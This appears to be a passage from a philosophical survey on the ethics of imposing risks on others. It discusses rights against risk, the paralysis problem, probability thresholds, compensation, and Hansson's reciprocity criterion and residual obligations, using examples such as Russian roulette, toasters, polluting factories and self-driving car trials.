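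Bowen tests this with a person who walks through door A, unaware that someone has locked door B. On Oberdiek's view, the locked door made the choice less autonomous. On another view, which Bowen develops from the work of Serena Olsaretti, the choice was autonomous, because the lack of an alternative was not the person's reason for taking door A. Anyone who adopts Oberdiek's explanation has to agree with him about this case.

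The sleeping housemate is a harder case for him. A bullet would have ended all her choices, but the chamber was empty, so her choices stayed as they were. Perhaps the shooter took away her option of sleeping safely that night, but that seems a small part of what is wrong with firing a revolver at someone's head. Bowen adds that babies have no autonomy to lose, though playing Russian roulette on a baby is surely no better than playing it on an adult.

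Oberdiek's account also only partly explains why the size of a risk matters. A one in six chance of a trap closes a path that a one in a million chance would leave usable. Raising the chance to five in six makes the act much worse, but it closes no further path. Oberdiek also accepts that some risks do not reduce autonomy at all, since a trap in a remote forest makes no difference to someone who lives and works in a city. His argument supports a right only against risks that meaningfully narrow people's options, which is a narrower right than Hansson wants.

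### Being at someone else's mercy

In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) think that such accounts do not fully explain what is wrong with the power of the person who imposes the risk. They start from two news reports. In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to take part. In 2020, cleaners at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that contractors had sent them without warning into rooms used by people with the coronavirus.

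Maheshwari and Nyholm take their explanation from republican political theory, mainly Philip Pettit's. Republicans hold that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could do so at any time. Power is dominating when its holder can use it at will and with impunity, and the people subject to it have no control over it. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, imposing a risk is dominating when it makes people's safety depend on someone with such power, or when it is itself a use of that power.

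The housemate can be in this position without knowing it. But the shooter fits the definition less well than the companies do. She would probably go to prison if anyone found out, so she acts with impunity only because nobody finds out. On this account, her victim's ignorance is part of the problem.

One might object that the cleaners' real complaint is about their employers' power over them, and that the risk is only a symptom of that power. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that a risk can deepen existing domination or extend it to a new part of life, as when a boss who already controls the cleaners' paid hours also gains control over their health.

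Maheshwari and Nyholm say less about the probability of harm. The degree of domination depends on how many options the power affects, how important those options are and how well safeguards restrain it. So an employer who can send cleaners into contaminated rooms at will seems to dominate them about as much if the chance of infection is 1 per cent as if it is 10 per cent. Babies and animals are also a difficulty, because Pettit's theory is about how to treat fellow adults. Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest that putting a baby at risk may be wrong for another reason, such as a failure of care, and that different risks may be wrong for different reasons.

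### A right against every risk, or only against high ones?

As Smith explains, David McCarthy holds that people have a right that others not expose them to risk, and that every exposure, however slight, infringes it. An infringement can still be permissible. Someone who suddenly falls ill and takes another person's drugs without asking, because they would otherwise die, infringes the owner's right but does nothing wrong. For McCarthy, an infringement is permissible if the reasons for the act sufficiently outweigh the burden on the person who has the right. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend his related suggestion that our compensation practices reflect a norm of holding people liable for the risks they impose.

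This right protects the housemate whether or not she finds out about the risk, and it protects a baby too. It also makes larger risks harder to justify, if the burden grows with the risk. But it doesn't explain why a risk that never harms someone is a burden to her, so the right still needs a justification.

Others consider whether we have a right only against risks above some threshold. Thomson examined this idea in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). Bowen reports that Thomson sees the appeal but thinks we have no rights against risk of harm. A philosopher who agrees with Thomson can still condemn the shooter, but must explain in some other way why the housemate would have been entitled to defend herself.

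A threshold makes the size of a risk matter too much at one point and too little everywhere else. Smith supposes that the threshold is 1 in 500,000 and that the shooter picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet. Each revolver has six chambers, so the risk is 1 in 600,000 and she infringes no right, yet it would still be permissible to stop her by force. McCarthy, following a suggestion of Thomson's, would say that even this game is impermissible because the player intends to impose the risk. Smith answers with a man who plays only because someone has promised him a slice of toast. His conduct is hardly better, even though he has no wish to endanger anyone.

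McCarthy argues against the threshold with an example about toxic waste. Dumping the waste in a pond gives one neighbour a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure to a harmful amount, while dumping it in a river gives each of a million people downstream a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If the threshold lies between these two risks, only using the pond infringes a right. Yet if the risks are independent, using the river has about a 63 per cent chance of exposing at least one person to a harmful amount. On McCarthy's view, using the river infringes a million rights and is the worse choice.

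Counting rights this way brings back the problem of the repairman at the leaking gas plant. If the weight of each infringement is proportional to the risk, the pond counts as 0.001 and the river as 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1, which are the expected numbers of people harmed. So the repairman has to go in, as he did under expected utility. McCarthy could spare him by letting the weight grow faster than the risk. Squaring the risk would work, but it would also make the pond and the river equally bad. Raising it to the power of 1.5 would spare the repairman and keep the river worse, but it is hard to see what could justify that exponent apart from the verdicts it produces.

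### The ground that Hansson's right needs

Hansson can leave much of this open, because his argument requires only that exposing people to risk calls for justification. He can then ask which reasons are good enough. In many cases, either lost options or domination can explain why justification is needed. But neither explains why it is needed when the person exposed is a baby, and neither helps much in determining how strong the justification must be.

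Bowen sketches a broader ground, a right that others not act in ways that could easily have harmed us. A ball balanced on the tip of a cone is in danger of falling even if it never falls, and the housemate's life was in danger in the same sense. This right protects her even if she was no worse off in the morning. But Bowen's condition needs only one nearby possibility in which the gun fires, so it does not explain why three bullets are worse than one.

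The view that duties depend on evidence does better on this point. People have an interest in staying alive and unhurt, and others have to respect that interest using what they know when they act. A higher chance of injury therefore requires a better reason for acting. The shooter's act seems to wrong her housemate, rather than being merely bad conduct, because the housemate's life gave her a reason to stop and a bystander could have made her stop on the housemate's behalf.

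For this reason, domination may matter more to the question of what can justify a risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm propose that Hansson's answer to the exemption problem also require that the system or interaction in which someone runs the risk not involve domination. This condition would limit the exceptions to the right, but the right would still cover very small risks, including those people impose on their neighbours by driving to work or making toast.

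## Can a right against risk leave ordinary life possible?

A person who makes toast might start a fire that kills a neighbour. Smith puts the chance at something like one in billions, and nearly everything people do near one another carries some small risk of this kind. If we all have a right not to be exposed to risk, it is unclear how anyone could live an ordinary life without violating other people's rights.

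Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a defence of a minimal state based on individual rights, asked how small a probability of a rights-violating harm would itself violate someone's rights. You have a right that I not kill you, so I seem to owe it to you not to do anything that might kill you, however small the chance, and driving through your town might. If your right is also absolute, meaning that nobody may infringe it for any reason, I may not drive there, however urgent my journey and however careful I am. The same reasoning forbids ordinary acts such as making toast, because they also carry some risk of killing someone. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Hansson writes that so strict a reading of rights "would make human society impossible".

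Property rights raise the same problem. According to *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, if I own my skin and nobody may affect my property without my permission, then even a trace of smoke that might irritate my skin infringes my right. Nobody could then light a fire without the consent of everyone the smoke might reach.

A project description from Stockholm University traces Nozick's difficulty to the assumptions that rights are absolute and that a right against a risk is as strong as the right against the harm itself. Nozick allowed that it might be permissible to infringe a right to avert a moral catastrophe, but that exception doesn't cover everyday acts such as making toast. Other rights theorists have tried to limit the right to larger risks, to let people pay for the risks they impose, or to let good reasons override the right.

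### Is there a probability small enough to ignore?

The simplest solution is to set a probability below which a risk infringes no right. A threshold somewhere between the risk of making toast and that of Russian roulette would seem to give sensible answers. Nozick doubted that his own tradition could accept such a threshold, because in that tradition even stealing "a penny or a pin" violates the owner's rights. If even the smallest certain harm counts, it would be odd to disregard a risk of death because its probability is low.

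Hansson accepts that the two cases differ. A theory could protect pennies and ignore one-in-a-billion risks of death without contradicting itself. He objects that a theory of rights provides no way to work out the probability below which a risk can be ignored. Rights protect each person against what others do to them, whatever the others stand to gain, and this gives no reason to set the threshold at 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in a million. Whoever sets it has to use other considerations, such as the benefits of the activities it would permit.

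A rights theorist could accept this arbitrariness. Speed limits and voting ages are also somewhat arbitrary, and we can still defend having them. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, rejects probability limits but warns against making too much of this objection, since his own theory also leaves a good deal to intuition. He is more troubled that the limit seems unnecessary, because if smaller risks need smaller justifications, we don't need a point at which they stop needing any.

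Small risks also add up, which is a harder problem. A limit applies to one act at a time, but each of us is exposed to risk by a great many acts. Suppose the limit is 1 in 100,000, and 100,000 separate acts each expose the same woman to exactly that risk of death. If the risks are independent, her chance of surviving them all is (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 37 per cent. She therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of being killed, even though nobody has infringed her right. At ten acts a day, she would be exposed to all 100,000 in about 27 years.

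A lower limit reduces the total but forbids more. McCarthy imagines someone who drives in the country every Sunday, just for pleasure, each time exposing a man who lives near the road to a 1 in a million risk of death. McCarthy thinks this is clearly permissible. The table shows what different limits imply for the drive and the woman.

| Highest permitted risk per act | Chance that 100,000 acts at the limit kill her | Is the Sunday drive permitted? |
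| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 63% | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 9.5% | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | about 1% | No |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 0.01% | No |

Most real acts fall well below any of these limits, so nobody's total is likely to get this high. But the right doesn't guarantee that, because it allows each person to impose risk all the way up to the limit.

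One could instead limit the total risk that a person faces in a year. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, ten drivers who each imposed a risk of 1 in 100,000 on the woman as they passed her house would use it up. An eleventh who drove in exactly the same way would violate her right, although the first ten had not, and couldn't know that ten others had already passed. A limit on the total can work only if somebody divides the permitted risk beforehand among those who impose it, through measures such as speed limits and emission permits. Any complaint the woman had would then be about that division rather than about a particular driver.

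### Risks that nobody can detect

Even an agreed limit on risk would be hard to apply. By Hansson's rule of thumb, studies of disease in human populations can reliably detect an increase only if it adds about a tenth to the existing rate. The lifetime risk of dying of a common disease, such as coronary disease, is around 10 per cent. An exposure could therefore raise that risk to around 11 per cent, killing one in every 100 people exposed, without showing up in even the most sensitive studies.

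The limits that people usually propose for lethal risks are much lower, at 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, and Hansson has had difficulty finding any above 1 in 10,000. He uses the term "ethical gap" for the difference between the risks that science can detect and those that people regard as minor. Because of this gap, an undetectable risk can be 100 to 10,000 times greater than the limit. He adds that the proposed limits show only what people accept, which may differ from what is acceptable.

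A factory could therefore impose a risk of 1 in 100 on its neighbours, a thousand times a limit of 1 in 100,000, without any study of them revealing it. Hansson suggests that regulators allow for this with an uncertainty factor, which here would be 1,000. If the risk is proportional to the dose, they would permit a thousandth of the smallest dose whose effects a study could detect.

Some scientists would rather ignore undetectable risks. In 1996 the Health Physics Society, an association of radiation specialists, advised against estimating the risk from doses below 5 rem in one year or 10 rem in a lifetime, on top of natural background radiation. Its reason was that such doses would most likely have no health effects. Hansson calls this position untenable. A person exposed to a 1 in 100 risk of death will also most likely suffer no effect.

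### Can people pay for the risks they impose?

Nozick considered letting people do risky things as long as they compensate anyone they harm. He saw two drawbacks, which McCarthy also mentions. Compensation for injuries does nothing for people who were afraid but escaped unhurt. It also raises the question of who should benefit from the risk, because someone who only has to pay for damage keeps all of the gain, whereas people whose consent was required could bargain for a share.

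Banning a risky activity disadvantages the people who can no longer do it, so Nozick argued that those who ban it to make themselves safer must compensate them. One of his examples is an epileptic whom others forbid to drive. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains how he uses this idea to justify the state. In his argument, a private agency that protects most people in a territory may stop outsiders from enforcing their own rights, because the outsiders' methods could lead to open conflict or fear of it, but the agency must then compensate them.

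This explains who should pay after a ban, but we still need to know which risky acts others may ban. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, calls Nozick's solution to that problem "radically mistaken" for risky acts that are not aggressive. He blames Nozick's method of deriving the principles of a just state from a state of nature, a situation without government.

McCarthy has a more detailed theory of compensation. He thinks we have a right against every risk, though not an absolute one, and that infringing a right generally creates a duty to compensate. So he must explain what a driver owes to all the pedestrians she passes without hurting them. She could pay each of them immediately. If someone has a 1 in 10 chance of losing $100, and is neutral about gambling with money, $10 is full compensation. Alternatively, she could guarantee to pay the $100 only if the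 loss occurs, which McCarthy calls the Natural Lottery Rule. He argues that this guarantee compensates the other person as fully as $10 in cash, because it leaves them no worse off whatever happens.

The Natural Lottery Rule is also far easier to administer than paying in advance. With a risk of 1 in 10,000, the driver who paid in advance would have to pay 10,000 times as often, and she would have to find out whom she had endangered and by how much. Under the rule, she only has to find the people she has hurt. She owes the other pedestrians nothing further, as most of us already assume. Stephen Perry and Arthur Ripstein have objected that closely related ideas are incompatible with central features of negligence law, but Handfield and Pisciotta reject this objection.

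But the guarantee is worth as much as the cash only if the driver is certain to pay, and someone without savings or insurance can't promise that. If drivers had to pay everybody in advance or else stay at home, the right would largely confine the poor to their homes and leave the rich free to drive. Compulsory insurance solves much of this problem for broken windows and broken legs, but it can't compensate the dead and does little for the victims of risks that are hard to detect. In Hansson's leukaemia example, about five of 15 patients would have a claim against whoever exposed them to the chemical, but nobody can tell which ones.

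Compensation also doesn't make an impermissible risk permissible. A billionaire who plays Russian roulette with strangers acts wrongly even if he pays generously whenever the gun goes off. McCarthy would agree, because he holds that imposing a risk without consent is permissible only if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person exposed. He relies on this condition, not on compensation, to answer the paralysis problem.

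How much it permits depends on the numbers. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. Suppose that someone who dies would lose 40 years of life. A toaster that exposes him to a 1 in a billion risk of death then imposes a burden of slightly more than a second, and a slice of toast may well be worth that. The 1 in a million risk from the Sunday drive imposes a burden of 21 minutes. If 100 people along the road each face this risk, the total is about 35 hours, which is a lot for a morning's pleasure. McCarthy is inclined to add burdens across people, which is how he explains why it is worse to endanger a million people by polluting a river than to endanger one by polluting a pond. His figure for the drive is only an illustration, and the real risk is presumably much smaller. But the drive could be wrong on his theory even though the risk to each person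 is slight.

Smith worries instead that this view trivializes rights. We usually think of a right as something that can't give way to another person's small pleasures, but on this view it can give way to someone's wish for toast. McCarthy suspects that our reluctance to accept trivial infringements is left over from the mistaken belief that rights are absolute. He also thinks we may not take small risks to large numbers of people as seriously as we should.

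This reply is convincing as far as it goes, because calling an act an infringement, in McCarthy's sense, means only that the act needs a reason, and people have a reason to make toast.

### The rights of people who impose risks

Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, objects to treating every risky act as an exception to a ban. He proposes that everyone has a right that others not expose them to risks of relevant harm without sufficient reasons, and also a right, within certain limits, to do things that impose risks on others. McCarthy counts a driver's freedom as one of the goods that can outweigh a pedestrian's right, whereas Steigleder gives the driver a right of her own, which others may not stop her from exercising. Banning all risks would put the rights of people exposed to risk above the rights of people who impose it, although everyone is sometimes in each position.

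The first principle still has priority. The driver can decide whether to drive, while the pedestrian has no say and may be badly hurt, so the driver has to show that her right covers what she is doing.

Steigleder then calls a kind of risk a "risk to freedom" if a general ban on it would restrict agents too much. On his view, people may normally impose such risks, but they need a special justification to impose any others, which he calls "risks to well-being".

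Many risks to freedom are minor. Someone may drink coffee while reading a borrowed book if she is careful and can afford to replace it, but she should put the coffee away if the book is a first edition that the author inscribed to the owner's grandfather. A person with a bad cold is quite likely to infect others, but Steigleder is inclined to think that she needn't isolate herself, at least in some circumstances, because isolation would be too great a burden on her compared with the harm a cold would do to them. She should still keep her distance and avoid especially vulnerable people.

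More surprisingly, Steigleder includes some risks of death, if the agent can control them well enough to be sufficiently certain that nobody will come to harm. His example is driving. The traffic rules in principle allow an attentive driver to avoid hitting any pedestrian who also follows them. If she stops paying attention, she imposes a risk to well-being and loses her permission. He prefers this explanation to one based on reciprocity, because many pedestrians don't drive.

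Imposing a risk to well-being requires one of three justifications. The people exposed may consent, although a worker's consent to breathing dangerous chemicals doesn't excuse an employer who could easily have made the work safer. Imposing the risk may protect a more important right. Or the risk may be an unavoidable part of a practice that protects everyone from greater risks, such as criminal courts, which sometimes convict innocent people. In this last case, Steigleder requires society to act as an insurer for those who are harmed, and doesn't allow it to endanger one group merely to make another safer.

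He also discusses risks that add up. The exhaust from one car has no relevant effect on anyone's health, but the exhaust from all cars together does. No driver imposes that risk alone or could remove it by giving up driving, so governments have to regulate it. Similarly, the yearly ceiling was no use until somebody shared it out.

The weak point is control, because a careful driver can't rule out a burst tyre, a heart attack or a child running into the road. "Sufficiently certain" must therefore allow some chance of killing somebody. If it means that the probability is low enough, Steigleder needs a probability threshold, which Hansson says a rights theory can't supply. But Steigleder also says that such risks don't normally lead to harm, and this may not be a claim about how often they do.

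### Harms that would need a special explanation

Smith makes that idea precise. He wants to explain why someone may make toast but may not aim a gun at a sleeper, even if the gun is picked from a set with so many empty revolvers that it is less likely to kill than the toaster. Nozick argued that activities like driving and mining are permissible because they are valuable to society and a normal part of people's lives. Smith replies that making toast would be no worse if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and that a version of Russian roulette would not become permissible if a society cherished it as a custom, like the deadly ritual in Shirley Jackson's story *The Lottery*.

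McCarthy's explanation was that the shooter intends to impose a risk. Sune Holm has suggested a variant in which what matters is that the risk is one of her reasons for acting. Smith answers with the example of a man who doesn't want toast and switches on his toaster only because it might kill his neighbour. The man is clearly nasty, but the neighbour may not break his fingers, or even smash the toaster, to stop him.

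Smith thinks the difference lies in whether the death would need explaining. If the neighbour died in a fire, we would ask whether the wiring was faulty, whether there was a gas leak, or why nobody raised the alarm. If the sleeper died, there would be nothing to ask, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and happened to be in this one. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it needs a special explanation beyond the act itself. Smith imagines ranking possible courses of events by how abnormal they are, with the most normal at zero. The abnormality of a harm is the number of ranks between the most normal course of events in which someone performs the act and the most normal one in which the act causes the harm. This number is high for toast but always zero for roulette, however many revolvers there are.

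Smith proposes that we have a right against acts that could harm us without anything sufficiently abnormal happening. On this view, making toast infringes no right, so the view doesn't trivialize rights. He also suggests a tentative reason for this right. If a harm occurs only because something abnormal intervenes, the agent is not fully responsible for it.

Unusually, the proposal implies that a group can't be at high risk while every member is at low risk. If someone in the group could come to harm in the normal course of events, then some particular member could. Smith applies this to the polluted river. If the poison could reach a harmful level in the water that people ordinarily use, dumping it infringes the right of everyone downstream, even if each has only a 1 in a million chance of being harmed. But if a high fence runs along the bank and trespassers face prosecution, anyone who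 was poisoned would have had to do something abnormal. Dumping may then infringe no rights, and Smith admits this could be true even if the chance that somebody would be harmed were still over 60 per cent.

*Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* argues that accounts of this kind are no use for making decisions. To rank an outcome, we need to know how normal it is compared with other possibilities, and we often know less about that than about its probability. Whether an event needs a special explanation is also an unreliable guide, because abnormal events don't seem to need one in abnormal situations. After an earthquake has cracked the gas pipes, nobody would be puzzled by a fire that started in a toaster. The article adds that technologies such as electricity, computers and AI can transform the world, and that the size of the resulting risks doesn't depend on how normal the new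 world would be.

Its main argument compares two equally probable and equally severe risks, one less normal than the other. If normalcy replaces probability, the less normal risk counts as smaller, and it could still count as smaller if it were somewhat more severe. Suppose we repeatedly have to choose between a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person in a normal way and the same chance of killing two people in an abnormal way. If we chose the abnormal risk 10,000 times, about 20 people would die instead of ten.

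This would be a serious objection if Smith wanted to make all decisions by normalcy. He regards probability as an equally legitimate way to think about risk, and mentions that one could also accept a right against highly probable harms. But his right still has problems. In Hansson's region with compulsory seat belts, 300 people a year can be expected to die on the roads. If each death would need a special explanation, such as a drunk driver or a failed brake, nobody there is at high risk in Smith's sense. It follows that the region as a whole isn't either, and that a year without any road deaths would be the normal course of events. Adding a right against highly probable harms wouldn't correct this, since each resident's chance of dying is small.

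Pollution creates the opposite problem. Smith supposes that the amount of poison reaching each person varies within a normal range, and that only the highest amounts are harmful. Smoke from a wood fire may well vary in this way. If so, lighting a fire on a cold evening is as much an infringement as Russian roulette, however unlikely it is to hurt anyone. We would again need permission from everyone downwind.

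### A right that gives way to sufficient reasons

The most promising solution is therefore to keep the right against every risk and let sufficient reasons override it, as McCarthy and Steigleder both do in different ways. It needs no limit on probability and doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay. Steigleder also considers what people would lose under a general ban, which handles Smith's case of the man who plays roulette for a slice of toast better than an appeal to intentions does. If we weigh only his act, the toast is worth as much to him as to someone with a toaster, and with enough revolvers the risk is just as small. But a general ban on shooting at sleepers would take no worthwhile freedom from anyone, because people can get toast in other ways, whereas a ban on heating food at home would affect almost everyone.

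Smith's test can still help to decide how good a reason for imposing a risk must be. When a harm would need no special explanation, the agent often has no further precaution to take. Relying on luck alone with somebody else's life requires a better reason than relying on a well-made toaster, whose failure would need a special explanation.

None of this settles which reasons are sufficient when a risk is serious and the benefits go mostly to others. Suppose a new road would shorten the journeys of a million people and bring heavy lorries past 100 houses. The lorry drivers are careful, a ban on lorries would restrict them severely, and an insurance fund would pay for injuries. Steigleder would also require that practices like this one make the people in the houses better protected overall. They might, if the lorries bring those people food and medicine, but the people would get the same benefits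 if the road ran past somebody else's house.

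## When may the right against risk be overridden?

A million shorter journeys do not by themselves justify the lorries on the new road, since the people in the 100 houses may make few of those journeys. But if danger alone were enough to stop the lorries, it would rule out nearly everything else too. If everyone has a defeasible right that others not endanger their health or property, the planners would have to show that stronger reasons override it. Hansson's exemption problem is to determine when reasons are strong enough to do that.

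The right against risk derives from the no-damage principle, which forbids harming other people and is part of nearly every moral theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson considers extending it to a no-risk principle, which forbids making such harm more likely. The extension works in much the same way for duties as for rights. A no-risk principle without exceptions leads to the paralysis problem, so Hansson keeps the principle and looks for the exceptions.

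One could also start from a general permission to impose risks and look for prohibitions. The results of the two procedures differ only when we don't know whether a risk is justified. Suppose nobody can say how a slight risk of death compares with a shorter journey. A theory that requires us to appraise the mixture of outcomes then gives no verdict, and the planners will probably build the road. On Hansson's approach, the planners have not yet shown that they may expose anyone to the risk, so they need a better argument.

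In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) also explains that risk analysts give reasons for accepting a risk as such, for instance that the total benefits outweigh the risk. He wants reasons for accepting that a particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith, is exposed to it. A good reason for accepting the risk as such may not justify her exposure at all.

### Five candidate rules

Hansson works towards his answer through a series of rules. The first permits a risk whenever the benefits outweigh it, whoever receives them. This rule would permit the polluting Swedish industry, because the country as a whole gains more than the neighbours stand to lose. Hansson rejects the rule because it lets people exploit one another in this way.

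In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson contrasts this kind of weighing with mainstream economics, where the usual standard is Pareto optimality. An arrangement is Pareto optimal if no change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Economists who keep to this standard do not weigh one person's gain against another's loss, but risk analysts routinely do. Hansson thinks the combination is especially hard on poor people. The economic standard rules out giving a poor woman money if the rich object, while risk analysis permits exposing her to a risk if the rich benefit enough, even if she objects.

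The second rule goes to the other extreme and permits a risk only if it brings a greater benefit to the person exposed. A similar rule is already standard in clinical trials. In *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004), Hansson calls this individualist risk-weighing, as opposed to the collectivist weighing of conventional risk analysis. It suits medicine, where a doctor can exclude from a trial anyone who stands to lose by it, but drivers in Stockholm cannot exempt the people they pass. Strangers' journeys do not benefit Hansson, yet their cars might hit him or their exhaust might make him ill, and his journeys impose the same risks on them. The second rule would therefore stop all car traffic and almost every other use of technology.

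In the 2000 talk, Hansson said that, barring exceptional cases, others should override the right only when this is in the exposed person's own interest. The later rules keep that idea but interpret a person's interest more broadly. For example, a woman may gain nothing from a stranger's journey but still benefit from a system that lets them both drive. The third rule therefore also permits a risk that belongs to a system in which several people run the same risk, if the system's benefits to the person exposed outweigh that risk.

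The third rule covers driving but not the exchange of different risks. Hansson imagines that a factory near your home makes a product you never use and emits a chemical that is very slightly dangerous to you. A factory far away makes a product you do use and emits a different chemical that endangers its own neighbours. One of those neighbours uses the product made near you but not the one made near them. Each of you bears a risk from which the other benefits. This looks like a reasonable exchange, but the third rule doesn't allow it because the chemicals are different.

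The fourth rule permits any risk that belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed, however long the chain of exchanges. Hansson's counterexample is a society with two classes of workers. The higher class leads protected lives, while the lower class does the dangerous work and is only marginally better off than it would be outside society. The fourth rule permits this because even the lower class gains something.

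The fifth rule, the reciprocity criterion, adds that the system must be equitable. A risk to a person is acceptable only if it belongs to a system of risk-taking that treats her fairly and leaves her better off. Under this rule, a lower-class worker can complain that she does not get a fair share of the advantages, even though she would be worse off alone in the forest. Hansson calls this proposal preliminary and says it needs to be specified in several respects before people can use it.

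### The rules applied to one example

Suppose that 1,000 people live in the east of a town and 1,000 in the west. The four versions of this example below give benefits and expected harms per person, in the same units.

In the first version, a factory exposes the eastsiders to a risk of 4 and gives the westsiders a benefit of 10. In the second, everyone drives, and each person bears a risk of 4 and gets a benefit of 10. In the third, there are two factories, one on each side of town. Each exposes its own neighbours to a risk of 4 and gives the people on the other side a benefit of 10. In the fourth, there are also two factories, but the eastsiders bear a risk of 9 for a benefit of 10, while the westsiders bear a risk of 1 for a benefit of 20.

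The standard rule in risk analysis permits a risk if the total benefits exceed the total risks, measured by expected value. Here it matches the first of Hansson's rules.

| Rule | One factory | Everyone drives | Two equal factories | Two unequal factories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard risk-benefit rule | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 1. Greater benefit to anyone | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
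| 2. Greater benefit to the person exposed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3. Own benefit, or same risk shared | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 4. Advantageous social system | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 5. Equitable and advantageous system | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

If the town had to choose, the standard rule would favour the unequal factories over the equal ones, because their total net benefit is 20,000 units against 12,000. A planner who follows Hansson would have to give up 8,000 units for fairness, or find a way for the westsiders to share their gains.

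Even if an average person would accept the whole package for himself, that does not show that a planner may impose it on Ms Smith. In the version with one factory, the benefit averages 5 and the risk 2 across all 2,000 people, so an average person would presumably accept. If he goes by expected value, he would accept all four versions, because dividing the totals by 2,000 cannot turn a gain into a loss. Asking what he would accept therefore only repeats the standard rule. It fails Hansson's demand for reasons that apply to Ms Smith, since she may live in the east, where she bears a risk of 4 and gets nothing. She may also have asthma or not want the product.

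### What an overridden right still demands

On Hansson's view, stronger reasons can override the right without cancelling it. A person who takes someone else's drugs in an emergency acts permissibly but still owes the owner something. Philosophers call such duties residual obligations. In *Rights, risks, and residual obligations*, Hansson and Peterson (2001) apply the idea to industries and other large organisations that impose risks. The main duties they identify are to compensate people, keep them informed, make improvements, search for knowledge and take an appropriate attitude.

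For one of the factories in the example, this could mean paying for its neighbours' medical treatment, telling them what comes out of the chimney, and fitting better equipment when it becomes available. The obligation to search for knowledge matters most where compensation is impossible. In the leukaemia example, the company cannot compensate the right people, but it can pay for research and report the findings. An appropriate attitude presumably rules out treating the neighbours' exposure as settled once the company has its permit.

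Hansson and Peterson argue that conscientious compliance with these obligations is an essential part of what makes it acceptable to expose others to risk. This is a stronger claim than that a company should clean up afterwards. If a company hid test results from its factory, exposing the neighbours to risk could become unjustified even if the factory belonged to an equitable system. The neighbours could then object to the exposure itself as well as the secrecy.

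Peterson and Hansson (2004), in *On the application of rights-based moral theories to siting controversies*, use the same list to discuss where companies may build plants. They describe a conflict between the residents' right not to be exposed to involuntary risks and an organisation's right to build, and argue that residual obligations can at least partly overcome this conflict. Because they also give the organisation a right, they are closer to Steigleder's view than the exemption problem suggests, since that problem is stated only in terms of the right of the person exposed.

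Compensation can also be part of the exchange that justifies the exposure. In the version with one factory, suppose the westsiders paid each eastsider 5 units in advance, whether or not she fell ill. She would gain 1 on balance and each westsider would gain 5, so the factory would then work to everyone's advantage. This payment is separate from the duty to treat the sick, which remains even when the exchange is fair.

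### Better off than what?

A system works to someone's advantage if it leaves her better off than some alternative, but the criterion does not specify which alternative. In the version with two equal factories, each eastsider has a net benefit of 6. She would have 0 if the town had neither factory, so she gains from the system. If the factory near her closed and the other stayed open, she would have 10, so her exposure lowers her net benefit by 4. If we compare her position with the second alternative, we are again requiring every risk to benefit the person exposed, and then neither factory could open.

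It is therefore better to compare the system with having no such system, but this comparison permits too much. Suppose that filters on both factories would cost each person 1 unit and reduce each person's risk from 4 to 1. Everyone's net benefit would rise from 6 to 8. Without the filters, the system is still equitable and better than nothing, so it satisfies the criterion even though everyone is running a risk for no good reason.

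Road traffic is a real case. *The Moral Case for Intelligent Speed Adaptation* (Smids, 2015) argues that speeding imposes unacceptable risks on other road users and that all cars should have technology that warns speeding drivers or limits their speed. The objection to speeding is that traffic would be better without it, even though traffic with speeding may well be better for everyone than no traffic, and drivers who speed endanger one another in roughly the same way. The available alternatives also change over time. *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?* (Müller and Gogoll, 2020) argues that if autonomous cars become significantly safer than human drivers, society should ban manually driven cars from regular traffic.

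Two of Steigleder's examples help show what is missing. A worker's consent to a dangerous job does not excuse an employer who could easily make the work safer. But a patient who will otherwise die may choose a very dangerous operation, and her choice normally entitles the surgeon to perform it. The worker, too, may be better off than he would be without a job, but his employer could offer him safer work, while the surgeon has no safer treatment to offer.

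The criterion would be more plausible if it required both that the person exposed be better off than she would be without the system and that those who run the system be unable to reduce her risk at a reasonable cost. The obligation to improve already comes close to the second condition. A company could then no longer defend an avoidable risk by arguing that life was much worse before factories, though what counts as a reasonable cost is still open.

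### Who decides where the system ends?

A company that wants to justify a risk has an incentive to describe the system as broadly as possible. Suppose each eastsider gets 1,000 units from society as a whole, through hospitals, electricity and so on. A new factory then exposes her to a risk of 4 units and gives her nothing. She still has 996 units, so the company can say that the risk is part of a system that works greatly to her advantage. If no other company does the same, the factory hardly changes anyone's share either. But if we treat the factory as a system on its own, the case is the same as the one-factory version, and the exposure is wrong.

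One way to draw the boundary is to count a benefit only if people could not have it without accepting risks of the kind in question. If everyone could veto the factory next door, both of the equal factories would close and everyone would lose their products. So the western factory's product fairly counts as a return for the risk from the eastern factory. The hospitals do not count as a return for the risk from the new factory, because the eastsiders could refuse the factory and still have hospitals.

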